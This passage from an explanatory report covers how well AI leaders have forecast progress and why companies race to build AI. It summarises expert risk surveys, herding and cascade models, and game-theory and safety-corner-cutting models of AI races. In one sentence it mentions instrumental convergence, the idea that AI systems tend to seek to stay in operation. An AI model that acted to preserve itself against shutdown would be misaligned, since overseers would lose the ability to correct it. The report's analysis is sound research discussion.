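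Some forecasts were also impressively accurate. In June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could work out new insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd.

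The correct forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, while the ones Altman and Amodei got wrong were about how soon people would use it. Five forecasts are too few to prove that leaders predict abilities better than adoption. But it would make sense, since they see the models early and don't have the same insight into how other companies work.

### Being right for poor reasons

A forecaster can have a good record of correct predictions without understanding what is happening. A better test is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 different events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen.

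Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts, because one surprise proves very little. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium kind by December 2027. He calls this "woefully off", but events with a 7% chance should happen about once in 14 times. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Todd's 7% gets (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have got 0.25. A forecaster's average score over many questions is a much better measure of accuracy than either of these single scores.

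Company leaders seldom give probabilities for events that anyone can check soon, so it is hard to tell how well calibrated they are. Amodei does give numbers, estimating a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, but nobody can judge his calibration from a forecast of one unprecedented event.

Leaders also profit from optimism, because it attracts investors and employees. A chief executive who said every year that AI was about to improve enormously, whatever the evidence, would have beaten most of the careful forecasters in 2025 and 2026, but would have done worst of all if progress had stalled. These forecasts would carry no information, because they would have been the same in either case.

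A leader's past predictions about slower-moving technologies help show how much credit to give their optimism about AI. In April 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none. His optimism about AI may still rest on good evidence, but he deserves little credit for it until he has correctly predicted that something would turn out less exciting than the public expected.

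Another sign of real knowledge is changing one's views when the evidence changes. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down in 2026, when he saw progress speeding up. Someone repeating a sales pitch regardless of events would be less likely to do that. Pachocki's forecast is also easier to test than most, because he named a range of loss at which he expects new abilities to appear. He called those abilities "transformative", which is open to interpretation, but if OpenAI keeps publishing its loss figures, outsiders will at least know when to look for them.

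The leaders had a financial interest in AI, but their forecasts were closer to the truth than those of the superforecasters, who had much less to gain from it. Still, the last 18 months are only a limited guide to whether the leaders' next forecast can be trusted. Progress was fast throughout, so nobody could see how their forecasts would do in a slow period.

### What AI will do to society

Long-run forecasts are much harder to check, and experts disagree about them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Each expert rated the severity of risks within their own expertise.

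On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also considered competition between AI developers or states, which could lead them to release unsafe systems, among the worst risks, at 16.6%. That figure fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions, when they assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

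These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the study defined catastrophe broadly. It counted any event causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, according to Saeri and colleagues. They warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

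The experts disagreed about which risks were most worrying. The researchers asked each of them to choose the three that concerned them most over the next five years. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, appeared on only 26.8%, and power centralisation came second with 23.5%. A company leader could learn from these answers that there were many serious dangers, but not which one to deal with first.

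Experts may disagree about AI risk partly because they have read different things. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Field found two groups of experts, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Although 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation.

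The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. They may have been unconcerned because they hadn't come across the arguments, or people who were already worried may have had more reason to read about AI safety. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Ignorance of the basic ideas doesn't explain why the heads of Anthropic or OpenAI keep building AI, because they have discussed those ideas for years.

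In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a credible probability needs either many similar past cases or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid, but nobody has anything comparable for extinction caused by AI. This is a good reason not to base a law on whether the risk is 5% or 15%, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the size of the risk.

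Other technologies have posed the same difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. His examples include a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem would be dust from untarred roads. People built whole towns around cars before they understood what cars did to the air and to cities.

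In 2015, OpenAI's founders could still have organised their work in almost any way, but ChatGPT was seven years away and they could hardly have known how it would affect schools or offices. In 2026, some of those effects are visible, but changing direction is harder because the largest companies are spending more than $700 billion a year on the assumption that AI will keep growing.

Collingridge's solution was to avoid relying on long-range forecasts. He argued that decision-makers should prefer options they can easily reverse, and watch closely for signs that they were wrong. By this standard, keeping a model on a company's own computers is better than publishing the weights, whatever the company believes about the future. But rapid progress makes his advice harder to follow. If a new model comes out every few months, researchers may still be studying the effects of the last one when its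 replacement arrives.

### A few hundred people

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen. He thought they had predicted recent progress correctly because they trusted the trends in computing power and algorithms, even when others laughed at the group. He expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He admitted that it remained to be seen whether the group would be right about the next few years.

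Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. It has mostly been right so far about AI's abilities. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

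But trends in computing power are little help in predicting how governments, workers or voters will respond, and Aschenbrenner's essay made confident predictions about politics too. He also had a stake in being believed, since he started an investment fund based on the same ideas. The group's members are also not independent judges. The newsletter Understanding AI described a Berkeley conference where many attendees expected AGI soon, Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise, and people who thought AI practically useless were less well represented. People who go to the same events and read the same essays can easily make the same mistake, so agreement among a few hundred of them is weaker evidence than a few hundred separate opinions would be.

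The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the claim altogether. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing term for many different kinds of automation, and that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. In their view, predictions of doom and predictions of abundance both make the technology sound powerful, which helps to sell it and distracts from the harm it already does to workers and others. This point about who benefits from dramatic forecasts doesn't depend on their low opinion of what the models can do, which now looks wrong, since a machine that only produced plausible text would be unlikely to solve Navier–Stokes.

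Narayanan and Kapoor have a more moderate view, which has held up better. In December 2024, they urged people to stop deferring to industry insiders on the future of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. The insiders have since forecast AI's abilities better than the 2024 advice would suggest. But AI has had little effect on employment and the economy so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, so the insiders may be right about AI's abilities and Narayanan and Kapoor about its economic effects.

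The two sides disagree most about AI research. A hospital may need years to adopt a new model safely, but an AI company can use one in its own research as soon as it works. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked, according to The Next Web. If that machine work makes each new model arrive sooner, slow adoption elsewhere will not give the leaders much more time to learn what they are building.

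## Kinds of fear of being left behind, and how to tell them from other motives

A leader who forecasts AI's progress well can still build AI out of fear of being left behind. Such a leader acts mainly to avoid the loss they expect if a rival moves first, but several motives fit that description, and they lead to different behaviour. One chief executive may copy a competitor who seems to know something they don't. Another may spend heavily after working out that missing a boom would cost far more than overspending.

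### Fear of who wins

In most markets, a company that falls behind can catch up later. Some AI leaders fear they couldn't catch up, because a rival whose AI systems were building their own successors might pull further ahead every month. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, described this fear in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said job losses, energy prices and security risks all feel small to AI's leaders compared with losing the race to somebody with worse values.

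His description combines the fear that any rival will gain a permanent lead with the fear that the wrong one will. A leader with only the second fear would mind losing only to particular rivals, such as the authoritarian states in Amodei's essays. One way to tell the fears apart is to ask what the leader would do if a rival they trusted were about to win. Fear of the wrong owner would then be a reason to stop competing, or even to help. But leaders who trust only themselves will never face that choice, so outsiders won't be able to tell which fear drives them.

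Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it hardly matters for competition whether leaders are right about the stakes. If they believe that winning the race to AGI would decide humanity's fate, they will spend more on research than they would without rivals. Trout's evidence that they believe this is mostly their public statements, which the AI Now Institute would call a sales pitch.

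### Copying people who seem to know

Herding means copying what others do, and it does not require fear of a rival. It can be rational, because other people's actions may reveal what they know.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better than B. Each person also gets an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The next person's tip for B cancels out the tip for A, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. The people behind her can't infer her tip from her choice, so they reason the same way. All 100 end up in restaurant A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

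Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described an informational cascade, which begins when a person does best to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to invest in an AI project. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, and investing makes sense only if it is more likely to be good than bad. Each investor has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier investors did but not why.

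Ann's evidence is good, so she invests. If Bob's evidence is also good, he invests. If it is bad, it cancels out Ann's and he tosses a coin. Carol sees that both have invested, but her own evidence is bad. She can work out what to do in three steps:

1. If the project is good, the chance that both Ann and Bob invest is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595.
2. If the project is bad, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195.
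3. Carol would see bad evidence 30% of the time if the project were good and 70% of the time if it were bad. The chance that it is good is therefore (0.595 × 0.3) ÷ (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7), or about 57%.

Carol is right to invest even though her own evidence is against it. But she would also have invested if her evidence had been good, so a fourth investor learns nothing from her decision and faces the same calculation. A thousand more investors could follow without adding anything to what Ann and Bob knew.

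Cascades are often wrong. If each investor's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that investors in this model eventually settle on the wrong choice is (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)], or about 25% when the evidence is 70% reliable. If they could all see one another's evidence, they would almost certainly choose correctly in the end.

Cascades also break easily. Suppose bad news about the project becomes public, and it is only as reliable as one investor's private evidence. An investor whose own evidence is also bad would now put the chance of success at 36% and refuse to invest. Bikhchandani and his co-authors mention a village in New Mexico where the share of growers using a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The corn yielded three times as much as the old kind, but the villagers decided it tasted worse, and two years later only 3% were growing it.

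There is also evidence that professionals ignore what they know. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), cites experiments in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own evidence.

The 1992 model fits an ordinary company buying AI better than it fits the companies that build it. A retailer may know little about AI except that its competitors have bought some. OpenAI has its own test results, and its position depends directly on what Anthropic and Google do next. The model leaves out this dependence, but the paper notes that when people conform because others' choices change their own rewards, conformity becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. If rivalry drives AI spending, one bad set of results is unlikely to end it.

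Critics also make two more general objections, that investors can learn from how much others spend, not just whether they spend, and that they can learn from market prices. Chari and Kehoe (2002) reply in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds reappear when investors can choose when to act, as they usually can in real life. So rivals may learn something from the size of a data centre budget, but they could still be herding.

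### Failing in company

Managers may also copy others to protect their reputation. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may ignore what they know and imitate other managers because it helps their careers, even though it is bad for society.

In their model, some managers are smart and others are not, and nobody knows which are which, including the managers. Smart managers tend to see the same evidence, while the others see random noise. Suppose one manager has invested and a second privately has bad evidence. If the second refuses to invest, the disagreement suggests that at least one of them is seeing noise. If both invest and the project fails, people may conclude that two smart managers were unlucky together. Moreno de Barreda (2011) sums up this advantage as "share the blame" in *Reputational Herding*.

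In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers may herd even if smart ones do not see the same evidence. They can herd just because the project looks more likely than not to succeed, since a manager who says yes will then probably be proved right and look smart. But a project that is likely to succeed can still be a bad investment. If it has a 55% chance of earning $10 million and a 45% chance of losing $20 million, the company loses $3.5 million on average by investing, yet saying yes is still safer for the manager's reputation.

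This theory applies best to people who can be dismissed. The chief executives of most companies that buy AI need to impress a board, unlike founders who hold most of the votes, such as Zuckerberg. In a survey by BCG (2026), a consultancy, half of 640 chief executives said that their job stability depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026. BCG's press release described this as a belief that their jobs were "on the line if AI does not pay off", which isn't quite the same, since getting a strategy right could mean spending less.

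The AI company Dataiku surveyed chief executives more directly about speed. Mollman (2025), in *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs*, reports that they feared moving too slowly and losing their jobs to someone who embraced AI faster. Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026) found that their fear had since shifted from falling behind to being held accountable for results. If so, copying should become less attractive, because "everyone else bought it too" is a weaker excuse once the board wants to see the savings. However, Dataiku sells AI software, so it has an interest in making chief executives anxious about both falling behind and showing results.

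Founders who control their companies may worry more about their legacy. Someone who has spent decades hoping to create AGI could find it painful to watch another person do it, even with no money or job at stake.

### When missing out costs more than overspending

A company can also rush into AI after a calm calculation, if it would lose much more by spending too little than by spending too much. Executives at the hyperscalers have defended their data centre budgets in roughly these terms.

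Suppose that a company must build now or not at all. If it builds and the demand never comes, it loses 100. If it doesn't build and the demand does come, it loses 500. Call the chance that the demand comes p. The expected loss from building is 100 × (1 − p), and the expected loss from waiting is 500 × p. Building is better when

500p > 100(1 − p), or p > 1/6.

The company should build even if it thinks the boom has only a 20% chance of happening. It will then probably waste its money, and critics will say it panicked, although it made the best decision available.

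The sum changes when other people bear some of the cost. Suppose that building also causes an expected harm of 200 to outsiders, for example because the company releases an AI system before anyone knows how to secure it. Counting everyone's losses, building is now justified only when

500p > 100(1 − p) + 200, or p > 1/2.

If the chance of a boom is between 1/6 and 1/2, the company gains by building, but the world as a whole loses. At 30%, the company's expected loss is 70 if it builds and 150 if it waits, so it builds. Including the harm to outsiders raises the expected loss from building to 270. The company could be well informed and still make this choice, so the solution is to make it pay for the harm, not to give it better forecasts.

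The example favors the company because it counts the full 500 as a loss to society. Much of what a company loses by missing a boom goes to a competitor that serves the same customers. If 400 of the 500 went to a rival, society would lose only 100 when the company waited, and building would do more harm than good even if the boom were certain.

Fear can also inflate the estimate of what a company would lose by falling behind. If a chief executive thinks that falling behind would be permanent and puts the loss at 9,900 instead of 500, building makes sense whenever the chance of a boom is above 1%, and no realistic forecast would change the decision. A decision based on a spreadsheet can therefore still come from fear. To tell whether it does, one has to ask where the estimate of the loss came from and whether the company would ever lower it.

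### Motives that need no rival

People also build AI for profit, for power, out of curiosity, and because they believe it will do a great deal of good. None of these motives depends on fear of a rival, though a rival can strengthen any of them. The unequal-loss calculation is the profit motive under uncertainty, and people call it fear mainly because the larger number is a loss.

These motives are hard to tell apart while everything is going well, because all of them lead people to build AI. Their effects differ more when something changes. The table shows what a leader with each motive would do in three situations. In the last column, the leader has private evidence that AI will be less valuable than everyone else thinks.

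| Motive | A rival slows down | Returns disappoint | Private evidence contradicts the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread of a permanent lead | Slows too, if sure that the rival really has | Keeps building | Keeps building unless a permanent lead looks impossible |
| Fear of the wrong owner | Slows only if the feared rival does | Keeps building | Keeps building unless the feared rival looks unable to succeed |
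| Copying people who seem to know | Takes it as bad news and slows | Stops soon after the news becomes public | Ignores it |
| Protecting a career | Slows too | Continues as long as others do | Keeps quiet and follows the crowd |
| Unequal losses | Spends less if that rival was the main threat | Stops when the chance of success falls below the threshold | Acts on it |
| Profit | Tries to win the rival's customers | Cuts spending | Acts on it |
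| Power or legacy | Pushes further ahead | Continues while money and influence last | Continues unless the prize looks empty |
| Curiosity | Carries on | Carries on while somebody pays | Investigates |
| Belief in the benefits | Carries on, unless others will deliver them | Carries on if people still benefit | Shifts to whatever would help more |

The best of these tests is how a leader responds when a rival slows down, because it separates people who want safety from people who want to win. A leader who has said "we would stop if they did" and then speeds up when they do fairly clearly wants to win. This test is also the rarest, because frontier AI companies have made only short pauses, and a rival may not believe that a pause is real.

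Disappointing returns are more common, at least among the buyers in IBM's 2025 survey. Yet the risk of falling behind drove 64% of them to invest early, up from 51% in the survey IBM (2024) published a year before. In BCG's survey, only 6% of companies planned to scale back if AI failed to deliver in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026).

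These answers fit career fear well. They also fit the unequal-loss calculation, because a company could lower its estimated chance of success from 50% to 20% and still be right to continue. They don't look like a simple cascade, which should break when bad news arrives, or like a search for quick profit. Some companies may just expect the returns to come later. A stated plan is weak evidence in any case, since it is easy to promise patience before the losses arrive.

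Private evidence may reveal the most about leaders' motives, but outsiders seldom see it at the time. Emails and board papers that come out in court can show whether a leader doubted a project while publicly praising it. Without them, similar behaviour across companies is weak evidence of motive, because companies that increase their spending in the same month may have copied one another or may all have seen the same impressive results.

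### The leader who expects disaster

The hardest case is a leader who thinks AI will probably end in disaster and builds it anyway. The best-known description of such people comes from Harris's interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, published on 27 November 2025. In its opening montage, transcribed by Cockatoo, Harris says they "feel they'll die either way, so they prefer to light the fire".

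The full interview shows that Harris was repeating the words of an unnamed friend, who had interviewed many of the top people at AI companies and sent back a summary. The friend reported that many of them, when pressed, fell back on determinism, the inevitable replacement of biological life by digital life, and the belief that this would be a good thing anyway. The friend thought they really wanted to meet the most intelligent being they had ever encountered.

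This is double hearsay, since Harris is repeating a friend's account of what unnamed people said. The line about dying is also the friend's interpretation of their feelings, which none of them can confirm or correct. The host, Steven Bartlett, said it perfectly described the private conversations he had heard about, but he had already explained that his own stories usually came through a friend too. Harris also described an unnamed co-founder who would accept a 20% chance that everyone dies for an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett had heard almost the same story from someone else, so both versions may come from a single remark. If the story is true, that co-founder is a gambler rather than a fatalist, because he thinks his choice could bring about utopia.

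Musk has come closest to saying something similar in public. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would be bad for humanity, and would at least like to be alive to see it (Fortune, 2025). But he also predicted that it would most likely be good. Nine months earlier, while raising billions for xAI, he had put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'*).

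A fatalist's reasoning depends less on how likely disaster is than on how much his own work changes the odds. Suppose a leader thinks AI has an 80% chance of killing everyone whether or not he builds it, so his building it adds no danger. If staying out would lower the chance even to 78%, it would save an average of 160 million lives, or 2% of about eight billion. Few people could carry on out of curiosity knowing that, so a leader who wants to carry on has a strong motive to believe the difference is exactly zero.

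Fatalism also can't explain by itself why anyone builds AI. It removes a reason to stop, but someone who expects to die either way still needs another motive to build it, such as curiosity or a wish to be present at a great event. Harris suggests legacy. He argues that nuclear war would leave nobody with anything to be proud of, but a person who built the AI that replaced humanity might still take pride in having created it. He offers no evidence that any particular leader thinks this way.

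Harris argues more convincingly that if everyone who builds or funds AI believes somebody will build it regardless, their belief helps make it true. A sincere fatalist should therefore reconsider when rivals agree to stop, because the disaster no longer looks inevitable. A fatalist who kept building would show that inevitability had been an excuse. The leaders who asked for binding limits in November 2026 don't look much like fatalists, who would have little reason to propose a rule.

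## Why well-informed rivals may race anyway

A leader can understand the danger, want a binding rule and still keep building until one is in place. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why. Its models are far simpler than the AI industry, but they show how people can know where a race leads and still be worse off leaving it than staying in.

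### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, describes two equally matched companies that must each decide whether to pause or race to build superintelligence. If both pause, nothing changes and both score 0. If one company builds it and keeps control, that company gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the builder loses control, both score −90. The scores follow the essay's suggestion that disaster might be nine times as bad as winning is good.

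The best choice depends on how likely the winner is to lose control. If that chance is 5%, a company that races alone scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. The table gives its average score in the other cases.

| | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses, its rival races | −14 | −26 |

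At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. It scores 5 instead of 0 against a rival that pauses, and −4.5 instead of −14 against one that races. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both know every number in the table, they race and score −4.5 each, although they would each have scored 0 by pausing together.

At 20%, racing is still better against a rival that races, but a company that expects its rival to pause now does best to pause too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who hunt rabbits alone if they doubt one another. Once both companies have paused, neither gains by racing, so nobody has to punish cheats, and each company only needs assurance that the other has really paused.

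With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. Amodei's and Musk's estimates of the danger both start at 10%, although neither man was estimating this exact risk. The essay concludes that an agreement to pause is possible in principle, and that the hard part is verifying it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman with an earlier version of the argument about states, which they called a trust dilemma.

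The more dangerous a company thinks the race is, the less assurance it needs that its rival will pause. At a 20% chance of disaster, pausing is the better bet if the company is more than about 44% sure that its rival will pause. At 12%, it has to be about 81% sure. Leaders who are only just worried enough to want a joint pause could therefore keep racing because of fairly small doubts about each other.

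To avoid a race, rivals also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other puts it at 20%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this and races too, because racing gives a payoff of −18 and holding back gives −26. Better information would help if it changed the first executive's mind, but giving more to the second would not stop the race.

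A reader of the essay objected that a leader might personally value winning much more than this. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think that whether they die or live almost forever depends on building it quickly. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the chance of disaster would have to pass 50% before the game became a stag hunt.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies races among many companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed. Once the market passes a critical size, the companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it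 raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

However, a company in their model can sometimes help itself by slowing down first. If it convinces its rivals that it is committed to moving more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Slowing down first wouldn't help a company in a prisoner's dilemma, because its rival races either way.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

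Companies can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

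A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much the team fears being beaten. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by D. The leader wants to be safe, but every precaution uses up some of its lead. It can work out how safe to be by considering what the second team would do:

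1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − D.
2. The second team would then get about s − D on average, because its AI would work with roughly that probability.
3. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average.
4. It is therefore content to lose as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is no greater than D/e.

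The leader sets its safety, s, to its lead, D, divided by the enmity, e, or chooses total safety if D/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.4. Winning would give the second team an average payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing, so it would reduce its safety and overtake the leader.

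The leader in this example knowingly takes a 60% risk of disaster, because a more careful leader would lose to a team that was just as dangerous. If enmity fell to 0.25, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. If the two teams were exactly level, they would take no precautions and disaster would be certain.

### When knowing more about rivals makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know anyone's, even their own. They thought the second case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

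If none of n teams knows anything about capabilities, they all choose the same safety. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Here μ is the highest capability a team can have, and every level between 0 and μ is equally likely. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

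| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capabilities raises the danger because some races turn out to be close, and teams in a close race cut the most corners. But in the right-hand column, teams that know only their own capability are in more danger than teams that know everyone's, so more information is not always worse.

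The finding depends on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its level of safety once, cannot respond to what its rivals do, and cannot make a deal with them. The first AI also settles the outcome permanently, so a team that comes second cannot recover.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep responding to each other, choosing at every moment how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Although they care only about profit, they can still hold each other back. They race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

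The boundaries are simple if disasters arrive at a constant rate, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety. Let α be how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of a company's top speed. Then

pacing can last if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), and racing can last if λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

The gap between these boundaries is (1 − g)β. Inside it, both companies would earn more by pacing but may race anyway. The gap exists only because each company is hurt by its rival's progress, so the harm of being left behind keeps well-informed companies in a race that neither wants. Faster safety research shrinks the gap and lowers both boundaries.

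In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that hides its new models until release can build a lead before its rival notices, so it gains more from cheating. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have made the race more dangerous under the first model, but safer under the second, when they published their loss figures in late 2026. The second model is probably more realistic for now, because companies release new AI models every few months and can react to one another. The first would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement let one company gain a permanent lead before anyone could respond.

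### Careful companies can make the same mistake

Dangerous releases can happen even without rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group of people who all want what is best for everyone will act too often if any one of them can act alone.

Suppose that five careful labs can each release a kind of AI system that is in fact unsafe. Each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one lab releases the system. In general, if each of N labs errs with probability p, the chance of at least one error is

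1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten labs it would be 65%. The labs may be right on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

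Real AI companies read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If all five labs always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 10%. For real labs, it is probably between 10% and 41%. But similar tests also make a lab that has missed a danger less likely to hear about it from another.

The labs could avoid most of these errors by pooling their evidence or holding a vote. If they released the system only when at least three of the five judged it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. A lab that cannot consult the others can still reason that if it is the only one in favour, four equally competent labs have looked at similar evidence and decided against release, so it has probably missed something. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people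 who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the curse.

This remedy is harder for companies that are also competing. A lab that holds back because it might be wrong gives its rivals a chance to release first. Once one lab has released a system by mistake, the others may face a real race, even if nobody wanted one.

The curse can also prevent a good agreement to slow down. If every company has to sign, a single company that wrongly judges the agreement to be bad can block it. A rule that takes effect once most companies support it would avoid this problem, but only if it also bound the companies that voted against it.

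One objection to Bostrom and colleagues' advice, which they raise themselves, is that society owes a great deal to people who refused to conform. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures. The objection is also weaker for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

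### An experiment with a simulated race

All these models assume how rivals will behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behaved when each played a company in a technological race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, and their main analysis covers 338 of them.

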